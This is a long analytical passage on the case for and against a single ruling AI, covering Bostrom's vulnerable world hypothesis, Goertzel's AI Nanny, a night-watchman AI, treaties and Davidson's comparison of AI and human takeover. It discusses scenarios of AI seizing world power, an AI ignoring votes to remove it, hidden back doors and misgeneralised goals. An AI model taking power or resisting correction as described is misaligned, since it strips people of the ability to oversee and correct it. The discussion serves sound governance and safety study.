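Bostrom's most direct argument for stronger government concerns inventions that let a few people kill millions. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, since scientists in other countries would have discovered it independently, and they could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, to extort money, or just to see what would happen. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks we are lucky that these are hard to make.

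His vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes the example. It holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
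- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Civilization could recover from that, so the hypothesis can be true without humanity losing its long-term future.

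Changing people's motives would do little against such weapons. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying device regardless of punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving their number might cut the total risk from such inventions by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next one will be, and for many possible weapons half as many attackers would still be more than enough.

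Bostrom therefore looks to very effective policing. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behavior. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

Policing within each country would leave some dangers that call for global governance as well. Governments could be tempted to use a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Bostrom also imagines an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt that many people.

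Unified control would not prevent disasters that nobody foresees. For example, fully coordinated decision-makers would still approve a physics experiment that could destroy the planet if they thought it was safe. A superintelligent ruler would help only if it understood physics better than the people who would otherwise have decided.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also says almost nothing in the paper about the downsides of surveillance and global governance, and warns readers not to infer from this that they are small. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is skeptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance. Even if Bostrom is right, the hypothesis supports better policing and global cooperation, which an AI could run but human institutions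 might also provide.

### AIs that would mainly keep the peace

An AI ruler justified by a few dangers might need only enough power to deal with them. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AI that exceeds humans in intelligence roughly as much as humans exceed apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its mission, and hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people would work out how to manage the "Singularity", a period of runaway technological change driven by superhuman AI.

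Goertzel's AI Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misunderstood its instructions. But Goertzel would also have it help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so its role would go far beyond keeping the peace.

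The argument for building an AI Nanny has five premises: (1) halting technological progress is impractical; (2) progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; (3) humans will become less and less able to monitor and prevent the dangers; (4) an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI trustworthy enough to bring about a good Singularity; and (5) a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. The last premise is a value judgment, and it rules out a permanent nanny. However, Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), includes a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

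Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise. *Nanny AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's view that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building an AI that is safe in general. Goertzel replies that the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals the same while it radically redesigns itself, and that the Nanny would not redesign itself in this way. He has a point, but the Nanny would still have to predict what billions of people would oppose and recognize when it had misread its goals. Goertzel admits that it might misread even the instruction to be open-minded. He answers that the project need only be better than the alternatives, which is Demsetz's test.

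The night-watchman proposal tries to narrow the ruler's job. It is named after the "night-watchman state", an idea the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized, in which government only protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. The AI would play this role among nations, stopping invasions, genocide and bioterrorism but leaving ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

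Unlike the AI Nanny, the night watchman would keep improving itself, so that people could safely build more powerful AIs without those AIs overtaking it. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. The rules for doing so would not name particular countries, since the United States and China might not matter much in a hundred years.

Giving the AI a narrow job limits the harm from some of the moral imperfections described earlier. An AI that gives no weight to autonomy can't keep people in comfortable captivity if it has no say over how they live. But the proposal also has the night watchman block premature claims to space, extortion in negotiations, and anything that would permanently lock in bad values or governments. All three tasks require moral judgment, and even peacekeeping does. For example, one reader of the proposal asked what the AI should do if China sent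 police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede from a state that was massacring it.

Another reader noted that banning war would change every other negotiation. Countries bargain today knowing that war is available as a last resort. If the AI removed that option, bargaining power would depend on whatever replaced it. On Earth, existing property rights might serve as the replacement. But nobody owns the rest of the galaxy, so the powers might have to settle how to divide it before they agreed to create the AI, although the proposal is meant to postpone such decisions.

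### Treaties and bargaining without a ruler

Opponents can accept that coordination problems are serious but deny that solving them requires a ruler. Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future, meaning one decided by competition: a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a defensive advantage large enough that a community could safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that there will be no world government, a 60% chance that strong cooperation will then fail too, and a 50% chance that defense will not have the advantage either. The probability is then at least 21% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). Making treaties work better could lower it without making anyone supreme.

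People have often solved collective action problems without a central authority. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved one spot along each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Internationally, governments limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

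These successes would be hard to repeat with superweapons. A fisher who takes the wrong spot is caught by the person whose turn it is to fish there, and the fishery can survive a few cheats. But a secret weapons program may go undetected, and a single violation could defeat the treaty's purpose.

Fearon's theory of war explains what better treaties would need. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two rational states should prefer a bargain that reflects each side's chance of winning. They may fail to reach one because each has private information about its strength and an incentive to hide it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose both agree that one country has a 60% chance of winning, so it should get 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later.

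Technology might reduce both difficulties. States could use cryptography to prove a fact about their weapons without revealing anything else, or put large sums in escrow that they would lose if they broke a treaty. They might even jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement automatically. But verification can be cheated. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software for an imaginary disarmament inspection. The winning program made an object with very little nuclear material pass for a weapon, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones.

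The night-watchman proposal depends on the same technology. Before the major powers let an AI police them, they would have to verify that its builders had trained it on the agreed rules and had not hidden a back door in it. If they could do that, they could probably verify much of what an ordinary treaty requires. The proposal includes a conventional treaty as a fallback if people don't fully trust AIs to be aligned.

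The AI would add a way to make agreements binding. The parties would have to verify it thoroughly once, and it would then enforce the agreement even against a country that had grown strong enough to ignore its neighbors. One critic of the proposal doubts that this adds much. The critic argues that governments could already make strong commitments, for instance by agreeing to attack anyone who broke certain rules, but don't because they can't decide what to commit to. This objection is strongest for disputes over territory and influence, and weaker for cheap weapons of mass destruction, where nearly all governments want the same outcome but have difficulty catching every offender.

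Treaties therefore look like a serious alternative for arms races among a few states, and possibly for space. The case for a single enforcer is strongest where one person acting undetected could do enormous harm. There is no sharp line between the two options, because a treaty organization that could reliably overrule any member by force would already be a world government.

### When the gamble on an AI pays

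A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the quality of a ruler trades off against the danger of having none. Suppose the baseline produces 1 unit of value a year and has a 0.1% chance each year of ending for good. It lasts 1,000 years on average, so it yields 1,000 expected units. A good AI ruler produces only 0.5 units a year because its values are imperfect, but its yearly risk of ending is 0.01%, so it lasts 10,000 years on average and yields 5,000 expected units.

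During the years when the baseline would have survived, each year is worse under the AI, so its yearly benefit *g* is negative. The AI still comes out ahead because it goes on producing value long after the baseline would probably have ended.

Nobody could be sure in advance that the ruler would be good, so let *p* be the chance that it is bad. If a bad ruler yields nothing, the gamble yields 5,000(1 − *p*) expected units, which is more than 1,000 as long as *p* is below 80%. If a bad ruler instead yields −1 unit a year for the same 10,000 years, the gamble yields 5,000(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, and the threshold falls to about 27%. If it yields −10 units a year, the threshold falls below 4%.

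The table shows how the thresholds change with the baseline and with the kind of AI. In the last row, the AI only keeps the peace, and human institutions still produce a full unit a year.

| Case | Baseline's expected units | Good AI's expected units | Highest acceptable *p* if a bad AI is worth nothing | Highest acceptable *p* if a bad AI yields −1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 27% |
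| Baseline's yearly risk falls to 0.05% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 60% | 20% |
| Baseline's yearly risk falls to 0.02% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% | 0% |
| AI only keeps the peace | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 45% |

Reforms that cut the baseline's yearly risk to a fifth of its original level would therefore remove the case for this AI, even if it were certain to be good.

The model assumes that risks stay constant. If the baseline faced a 0.1% yearly risk for 500 years and then became as safe as the AI, it would yield about 6,460 units, compared with the AI's 5,000. A guardian like Goertzel's could do better than either. If it ruled for 200 years at 0.5 units a year and then handed over to human institutions that had become equally safe, the total would be about 9,900 units. That assumes the guardian gives up power on time and people use the 200 years to make their institutions that safe.

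The model also gives distant years the same weight as near ones. If that weight fell by more than about 0.08% a year, the baseline would do better than even an AI that is certain to be good, because the AI's advantage comes so late.

The model has other omissions that can't be reduced to a single number. A real ruler could fall anywhere between good and bad, and might improve or get worse. The figures leave out the harm of establishing the AI's rule and the loss *L* if that rule collapsed. The model also ignores how the ruler distributes value and whether people accept its authority. It treats *p* as known, but the people estimating *p* may be the ones who want to build the AI.

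Finally, developers could delay the AI instead of building it now or never. Under the original baseline, waiting ten years adds about a 1% chance that everything ends first. Using that time to lower *p* by one percentage point would be enough to offset the added risk.

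## Correcting a bad ruler when no rival exists

In the earlier calculation, gambling on an AI ruler stopped being worthwhile once the chance of a bad one, yielding −1 unit a year for 10,000 years, exceeded about 27%. If people could remove that ruler after a century, the threshold would rise to about 78%, even if nothing of value followed. Whether the gamble is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can correct a bad ruler. Many of the forces that limit bad governments today come from outside their borders.

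### What limits a bad state today

Bostrom lists several of these forces. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Discoveries made abroad may eventually reach it, and better-run societies give its reformers and revolutionaries a model to copy. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

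Competition and intervention put pressure on a government whatever its leaders believe. Competition can also change how a dictator treats his people. A dictator who fears invasion has a reason to build up industry and education, because a poor country fights badly, while one who fears only his subjects may prefer to keep them poor and disorganized. Emigration rescues the people who leave, even if the regime never changes. Foreign ideas and examples can show those who stay that their government is failing, which they might not otherwise know.

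These checks often fail, and invasions kill many people. A government can close its borders, and North Korea has stayed poor and repressive for decades next to a rich, democratic South Korea. A world of many states therefore offers only a chance of correcting a bad ruler.

### Ten states and one ruler

Dividing the world among several governments does not by itself make bad rule less common. If ten states with equal populations each have an independent 20% chance of having a bad government, then on average 20% of people live under bad rule, the same as under a single world ruler with a 20% chance of being bad. But the chance that everyone lives under bad rule falls from 20% with one ruler to about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) with ten states, and the chance that more than half of the states have bad governments is 0.6%.

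The average at the start is the same either way, but if some good states remain, they can help the others recover, which can improve the average over time. Suppose each good state has a 0.1% chance per year of going bad, and each bad state has a 2% chance per year of reforming. The share of bad states then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or just under 5%. Starting from 20%, it takes about a century to fall below 7%.

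A single ruler that never changes and that nobody can reform keeps its original 20% chance of being bad. That chance would need to start below 5% to match the ten states in the long run. However, if good states went bad at 0.5% a year, the share of bad states would stay at 20% and the ten states would have no advantage on average.

The figure of one in ten million also depends on the states failing independently, which real governments don't do. They copy one another's ideologies, and a war or depression can hit many of them at once. Countries also tend to move toward and away from democracy in regional waves, a pattern that *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) uses in its statistical analysis.

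Suppose there is a 10% chance of a common cause that makes all ten governments bad. Otherwise, each has an independent chance of about 11% of being bad, which keeps its overall risk at 20%. The chance that everyone lives under bad rule is then 10%, roughly a million times higher than if all the risks were independent.

| Arrangement | Expected share of people under bad rule | Chance that everyone is under it | Chance that someone is under it |
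|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten independent states | 20% | 0.00001% | 89% |
| Ten states, 1% chance of a common cause | 20% | 1% | 88% |
| Ten states, 10% chance of a common cause | 20% | 10% | 72% |

If all ten governments relied on copies of the same AI, a flaw in that AI would affect all of them. Having ten states would then offer little more protection against the flaw than having one ruler.

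The single ruler does better in the last column of the table. If one bad government could devastate the whole world, as might be possible with cheap weapons of mass destruction, the important number is the chance that at least one government is bad. That chance is 89% with ten independent states and 20% with one ruler. The case for several states is therefore strongest when a bad government mostly harms its own people.

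In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Robin Hanson suggests that weak government in the past left much of life to competition, which weeded out dysfunctional cultures. A much more competent form of government would need less competition. It would speed up decline in places that used it for bad goals and improvement in places that used it well. Hanson expects this wider spread of outcomes to be beneficial in the long run, though the transition may be painful.

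Hanson's optimism depends on there being many places, so that the successful ones can outlast or replace the failures. Under a single very competent ruler, the world would get only one outcome from the wider range of possibilities. Hanson also measures success by whether a society survives and spreads, which does not guarantee that its people live well.

### Markets, elections and a superintelligent planner

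*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that markets and democracy would remain the best institutions even in a far future with advanced AI and settlements in space. It examines whether each of the standard arguments for these institutions would still hold. Several of these arguments also apply to a superintelligent ruler that is mostly benevolent.

Goldstein and Salib's argument for markets begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit, meaning that people can't easily put it into words. A woman may be unable to say what a shorter commute is worth to her, but she reveals it when she chooses between two apartments with different rents and commutes. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could make it easier to combine information without markets, but they doubt that it could replace markets in drawing the information out.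 On a stronger version of Hayek's view, the information doesn't exist until someone faces a price and makes a choice.

A superintelligence might get around the weaker version of Hayek's argument by predicting people's choices from their past behavior. It could not get around the stronger version by prediction, but it could let people trade. The argument therefore counts against an AI that assigns everyone's job and home, but has little force against one that keeps the peace and leaves markets alone.

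Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a planner could beat the market even if it had all the information it needed and wanted only to maximize welfare. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Governments can use one-off transfers of wealth to reach whichever efficient outcome they prefer, so the planner could at best get the same result more cheaply.

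Those ideal conditions rule out monopolies, pollution and costly negotiations. Goldstein and Salib expect technology to reduce some of these problems, for example by making it cheaper to detect fraud and enforce contracts. But comparing a market without failures to a real planner would repeat the mistake that Demsetz criticized, this time in the market's favor. The result also equates welfare with people getting what they prefer. If pleasure or friendship matters in itself, an efficient market might still leave people worse off than they could be. An AI that understood better what is good for people could then improve on the market, but it could do great harm if its understanding were worse.

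The argument from public goods is based on selectorate theory, according to which a leader needs the support of a "winning coalition" to stay in power. This coalition is about half the voters in a democracy but may be only a few people in a dictatorship. Suppose the leader of a country of one million people has $100 million. He could spend all of it on a public project worth $500 to each citizen, or pay it to his supporters. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can pay them $100,000 each, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 500,000, he can pay them only $200 each, so the project is the better way to win them over.

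A single ruling AI needs no supporters, so it has no cronies to pay. This removes a common cause of bad policy in dictatorships, but it also leaves the AI with no political reason to provide public goods. People would get the public goods the AI values and might never get the ones it overlooks.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a related fear that governments will neglect their citizens once AI does most of the work. People who fear this compare such governments to "rentier states". The standard example is a Gulf state that owns its country's oil and needs only a few citizens to extract and sell it. Goldstein and Salib reply that private citizens would own the AIs in a liberal society, so the government would still depend on those citizens for taxes. This reply does not apply to a ruling AI that owns the means of production. That AI would resemble the oil state, but it wouldn't need even a few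 citizens to do the work.

Democracy can also make a government's promises credible. Goldstein and Salib take this argument from a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite sets taxes and the poor can revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the elite would rather promise to share its wealth. But everyone knows the elite could break its promise once the danger passes, so the poor revolt anyway. If the elite instead gives the poor the vote, ordinary voters control taxes from then on. The elite would need broad consent or a coup to reverse this, so the poor have reason to accept the deal.

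A ruling AI that can suppress any revolt does not need to make such a deal. Goldstein and Salib suggest that future rulers may still face threats, because new weapons could strengthen ordinary citizens and AIs working for the state might have goals of their own. This is a good point about governments in general, but an AI that could not contain those threats would not be a singleton. An AI could still make credible promises if people could inspect its goals before it took power and those goals never changed. It would keep its promises because it wanted to, since nobody could force it to.

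Economists disagree about how much people would lose if their ruler had no fear of revolt. Ludwig von Mises thought that this fear forces dictators to choose the same policies as a democracy would. Bryan Caplan criticizes this claim in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2008). If Mises was right, people ruled by an AI they cannot overthrow would lose a powerful check on their ruler. They would lose less if dictators can already ignore public opinion much of the time.

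Karl Popper's defense of democracy holds even if voters know little about policy, because they only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, without bloodshed. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will matter more in the far future, when policies will be more uncertain and rulers may live much longer.

This argument applies even to a highly intelligent AI. Such an AI might predict the effects of its policies far better than any voter, and so avoid many errors it could recognize, but it would not recognize a missing value as an error. A ruler that locks people up for their safety would see injuries fall and judge the policy a success, even though its subjects would vote it out at the first opportunity.

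Elections are much worse at correcting failures that voters don't feel. Animals and future people can't vote, and the citizens of a common-sense utopia might never notice how much more they could have achieved. A superintelligence with mostly good values might handle those problems better than voters would. Popper's argument is therefore strongest for errors that hurt the people who would be voting.

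Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about moral beliefs. People may avoid arguments that could change their minds, but doing so makes it harder to win followers when others are competing for them. A visionary who retreats to the desert may die without passing on his views, while an evangelist who preaches to everyone has to listen to their replies and may be persuaded. If open debate favors true ideas over merely catchy ones, views should improve over time. A ruler without competitors could avoid unwelcome arguments without losing followers to a rival, though one that wanted to learn might seek them out.

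They concede more on the argument that voters pool information well. If 101 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The advantage of pooling shrinks as individual predictions become more accurate, and a superintelligence might be more reliable than any electorate.

Goldstein and Salib also give a calculation. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power and rule indefinitely. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum possible value. Markets and democracy are certain to produce 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt has an expected value of only 10%.

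On these assumptions, the group would need a 90% chance of success to match the liberal alternative. But Goldstein and Salib mention a case in which liberal institutions would produce only 15% of the maximum, which lowers the required chance to 30%. Even an unreliable ruler can therefore be a better choice than liberal institutions if those institutions would achieve very little.

### Evidence from democracies and autocracies

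No past ruler resembles a superintelligence, but many people have made a similar case for human autocrats. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in 2009 that a reasonably enlightened one-party government could impose difficult policies that a society needed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite his argument as an example of the view that democracy does little for growth or even holds it back.

They test this view with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. GDP per person in the democracies averaged about four times that in the nondemocracies, but this gap could have many causes. Countries also often become democratic just after a temporary fall in GDP, so an ordinary recovery can look like a benefit of democracy.

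Their main method therefore compares each country with itself over time. It adjusts for worldwide changes in each year and for the country's GDP in the previous four years. The results suggest that democracy adds about 0.8% to GDP per person each year, and that about 96% of any gain carries over to the next year. The gains add up to about 17% after 25 years and 21% in the long run. The long-run estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 35%.

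This method assumes that countries that became democratic were not already on a different economic path from others with similar past GDP. Acemoglu and colleagues check the result in two other ways. First, they weight countries by how likely they were to democratize given their past GDP, and find a gain of 20% to 25%. Second, they use regional waves of democratization to isolate political changes that did not arise from a country's own circumstances, and find a gain of about 25% after 25 years. A wave could coincide with a regional boom, so they try to separate the two.

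A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year, which matters a great deal to a country but is small compared with what people might expect from a superintelligence. The study is evidence that freedom from voters does not make human rulers better for growth on average. Autocracies may still do better in some areas. *Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020) uses 200 years of data from most of the world's countries and concludes that industrialization is one of the few areas where autocracies have an advantage.

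For a single ruler, how much economic growth varies among autocracies is more relevant than their average growth. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* reports, using data from more than 180 political systems going back to 1789, that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, both between countries and within the same country over time. It also finds signs that single-party autocracies grow faster than those dominated by one person, which suggests that even limited constraints on a ruler may help.

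Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, measured how much individual rulers matter by studying leaders who died in office. A leader's death from a heart attack or an accident is unlikely to result from the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterward is better evidence of the leader's influence than a change after an election. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries, of whom 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents. They found that leaders affect growth, most strongly in autocracies with few limits on the leader's power.

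*Leader Value Added* interprets Jones and Olken's result as a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points in leaders' contributions to annual growth. At that rate, the economy would be about 16% larger after ten years under a leader one standard deviation above average than under an average leader. According to the paper, this is of little help in judging whether any particular leader was good. An early draft by Jones and Olken (2004) also claimed that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died, but the abstract of the 2005 version does not repeat the claim.

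An AI would not come to power the way most dictators do, and its makers would at least try to give it good values. The average record of autocrats is therefore weak evidence about how well it would rule. The wide spread of outcomes under autocrats is more likely to apply to AI rulers too, because more depends on what a leader is like when nobody can overrule them.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

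Economic failure does not necessarily weaken a regime's hold on power. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* notes that communist governments gave people poor incentives to produce consumer goods but good incentives in areas the governments cared about, including the military and the secret police, where their performance was often world-class.

Even so, the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Caplan asks in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) whether this was inherent or accidental. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before other countries defeated it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China relaxed its controls after Mao's. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes Caplan's view that such regimes have ended through foreign defeat or because a new leader made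 them less totalitarian.

Caplan thinks free countries also contributed to the second kind of ending. A totalitarian state that isolates its future leaders from the outside world risks falling dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets those leaders learn from freer countries, they may lose faith in the system. He therefore thinks the most dangerous technology would be any that solves the problem of succession, and the most dangerous political trend would be movement toward world government.

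Rule by a single AI could combine two dangers. The AI need not grow old or choose an heir, and its subjects would have no freer country to look to. It might still change by modifying itself, but nobody could count on the change being an improvement.

Caplan's argument relies on only a few regimes, and none of them ruled the world. *Stable totalitarianism* adds that a lasting regime would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, and that no past regime came close. His cases show how bad rule has ended, but they can't establish that it would otherwise have lasted forever. The regimes were also extreme tyrannies. A mildly flawed AI might do less harm each year than any of them, but more in total if it lasted long enough.

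### Diversity inside the ruler's domain

A good singleton could try to replace some of what it had removed. Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately maintain varied societies and regional differences. A superintelligent singleton might also use evolutionary methods to create more diversity if this served its goals. For example, a singleton could let one region try high taxes and another low taxes, protect critics of both policies, and allow people to move between the regions.

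This would restore several of the checks on a bad state. People could leave a badly run region, or demand that it copy reforms from a better one. The AI could remove a cruel local government, as a foreign army might today, probably with far less bloodshed. This system could correct mistakes made below the top level better than the present one does, because no local dictator could close the borders.

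Regional diversity would work less well for correcting the AI's own mistakes. Suppose an AI that gives no weight to autonomy divides the world into regions with different amounts of freedom. The freest region has more accidents, but people keep moving there. This is good evidence that people value something the AI's goals omit. But an AI that judges the regions only by safety may conclude that the free region has failed and shut it down. Diversity can help correct this kind of mistake only if the AI is prepared to learn what to value from people's choices.

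The AI could go further and promise to step down or accept new goals if enough people voted for the change. There would still be no outside correction, because the AI would control whether the vote took effect, and nobody would have the power to stop it if it changed its mind. In a democracy, elections don't depend on the permission of any single official. A president who cancels an election may face judges, soldiers, local officials and crowds who refuse to go along, and other countries may also object.

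Even if people could correct the AI only with its permission, correction could still be valuable, depending on what the AI did when it disagreed. If it gave way only when persuaded, critics could correct its factual errors, but it would reject any criticism that seemed wrong by its own values. If it accepted a vote even when it believed the voters were mistaken, people could correct many other faults, as long as those faults did not undermine its respect for the vote.

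Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of being bad. If 90% of bad AIs would obey a vote to remove them, the chance of being stuck with a bad ruler falls to 2%. If only 30% would obey, it falls only to 14%. The 30% figure is plausible for an AI that doesn't value autonomy, since it may care little how people vote. It is less plausible for an AI that is mistaken about something unrelated, such as how to treat digital minds.

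The vote would also have to reflect what people really wanted. Goldstein and Salib warn that someone with enough computing power could create large numbers of AI voters who shared that person's preferences. They suggest capping AIs' total share of the vote, restricting how quickly AIs can reproduce, or denying the vote to any AI built to serve a particular person. A constitution could protect such rules in a liberal democracy, but a single ruling AI would itself have to enforce the limits on creating voters who favored it.

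If people are unwilling to rely on this, they could choose not to let a superintelligence rule. Goldstein and Salib describe an AI that studies moral questions, proposes policies and defends them in public debate, but has no special ability to put them into effect. Voters could ignore its good advice as well as its bad, and Goldstein and Salib admit that it might have little influence. This arrangement would preserve outside correction, but the AI could not solve the coordination problems that made a single ruler attractive.

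### An AI that obeys its operators

Another way to keep humans in control is to build an AI that always tries to do what its operators want. If it governed badly, they could tell it to stop. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that such obedience would be catastrophic in the long run, because it would give enormous power to whoever operated the AI. Even if the first operators were kind, power might corrupt them or bad people might replace them, and the AI would still obey.

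Friederich uses Bostrom's distinction between risks that come from a transition and risks that last as long as a certain state of affairs. The danger of building an AI with the wrong goals is mostly of the first kind, and would largely disappear once developers knew how to avoid it. The danger from an obedient AI would last as long as people had one. If there is a 1% chance each year that its operators begin to abuse it, the chance of abuse is about 63% within a century and over 99% within five centuries. At 0.01% a year, the chance within a century is only 1%. Friederich's claim that disaster is almost certain therefore requires the yearly risk to stay well above zero for a very long time.

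He thinks laws about who may use the AI, and for what, would not be enough. An AI that obeys a political leader is like an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law, and other people might be unable to stop the leader. He also doubts that several groups with obedient AIs could safely keep one another in check. Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear line between using a weapon and not using it, but an AI attack could be covert and easy to deny.

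Friederich would rather have AI systems that no individual can take over. He compares them to universities, whose norms help them resist pressure from powerful people, and to a constitutional court. These AI systems would respect human rights and support human welfare across generations, but would also have some goals of their own. He admits that some of these goals might be unexpected, such as a preference about whether people live in large cities.

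His argument shows that if the AI obeys a few operators, they become the rulers, and everyone else still has no way to correct whoever rules them. But an AI that can refuse a would-be dictator's orders can also refuse a justified demand for reform. To refuse the dictator but accept the reform, it would have to judge who was entitled to change it, and a mistake in that judgment would be very hard for anyone to correct.

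## A flawed AI compared with a human holding the same power

If an obedient AI lets the people who command it rule, the realistic alternative to a ruling AI may be one person or a small group with the same power. Neither kind of ruler would face elections or foreign rivals, so the comparison depends mostly on how each would behave when nobody could stop it. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leans toward thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a human doing so. He calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

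### Davidson's case for the AI

The argument starts from the premise that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while today's AI models are kinder, more patient, more honest and less selfish than most people. Davidson thinks the cause of this difference may last. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from selfishness that others don't notice. AI developers, by contrast, work hard to reward models for being helpful, harmless and honest. They can also watch a model constantly during training and inspect some of its reasoning, whereas a society can't see what its members are thinking.

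Davidson adds that humans are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals might neglect people, but it would have no reason to enjoy hurting them. He also expects an AI capable of taking over the world to be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes with threats or dangerous technologies. The competence argument is weaker, because he accepts that a human following an AI's advice could do equally well.

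The claim about evolution is too simple. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* cites the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often offer an even split, so evolution and culture produced some fairness as well as selfishness. The same commenter argues that people talk more nicely than they act, and that AIs facing human incentives might behave much as humans do. A ruling AI would at least lack some of those incentives, since it would have no children to favor or old age to fear.

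### Alien values and training for results

Davidson raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that an AI might care about things that seem pointless to humans. He doubts this because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both learn. The second is that an AI might revise its concepts as it learned more, much as people today reject moral views that were common a thousand years ago. He points out that human rulers' values could shift for the same reason.

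A LessWrong commenter objected that neural networks trained by trial and error often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumors learned to identify rulers, presumably because the two appeared together in its training images. Another commenter replied that this doesn't show alien values, because "look for rulers" is an understandable goal, even though it is the wrong one. The first commenter agreed but expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, and admitted this was only an intuition.

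It may not matter much whether people can understand a ruler's wrong goal, because an AI could pursue something they easily understand and still leave out most of what they care about.

The other objection is that future AIs may be trained differently. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train AIs mostly on tasks in programming, research and games that software can score. Davidson suggests that such training could produce a strong desire to solve hard problems, a habit of avoiding anything not strictly necessary for the task, or an aversion to the clock showing that a project is late. None of these drives is cruel, but an AI that took them to an extreme might fill the future with efficient work that benefits nobody.

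He still expects some training in kindness to have an effect, so he thinks these AIs would waste much of the future but also create a lot of value. The balance might depend on the AI's job, since developers would probably train an AI counselor heavily on considerate behavior and a logistics AI much less. He proposes training programming agents in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and graders would sometimes check how the agents had treated them.

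### Who would actually take power

A flawed AI should be compared with the kind of person likely to seize power, because a random person will not end up ruling the world. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to seize power with AI. Davidson expects a successful usurper to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. But an AI that seizes power would also be atypical, since its makers presumably tried to prevent a takeover and failed.

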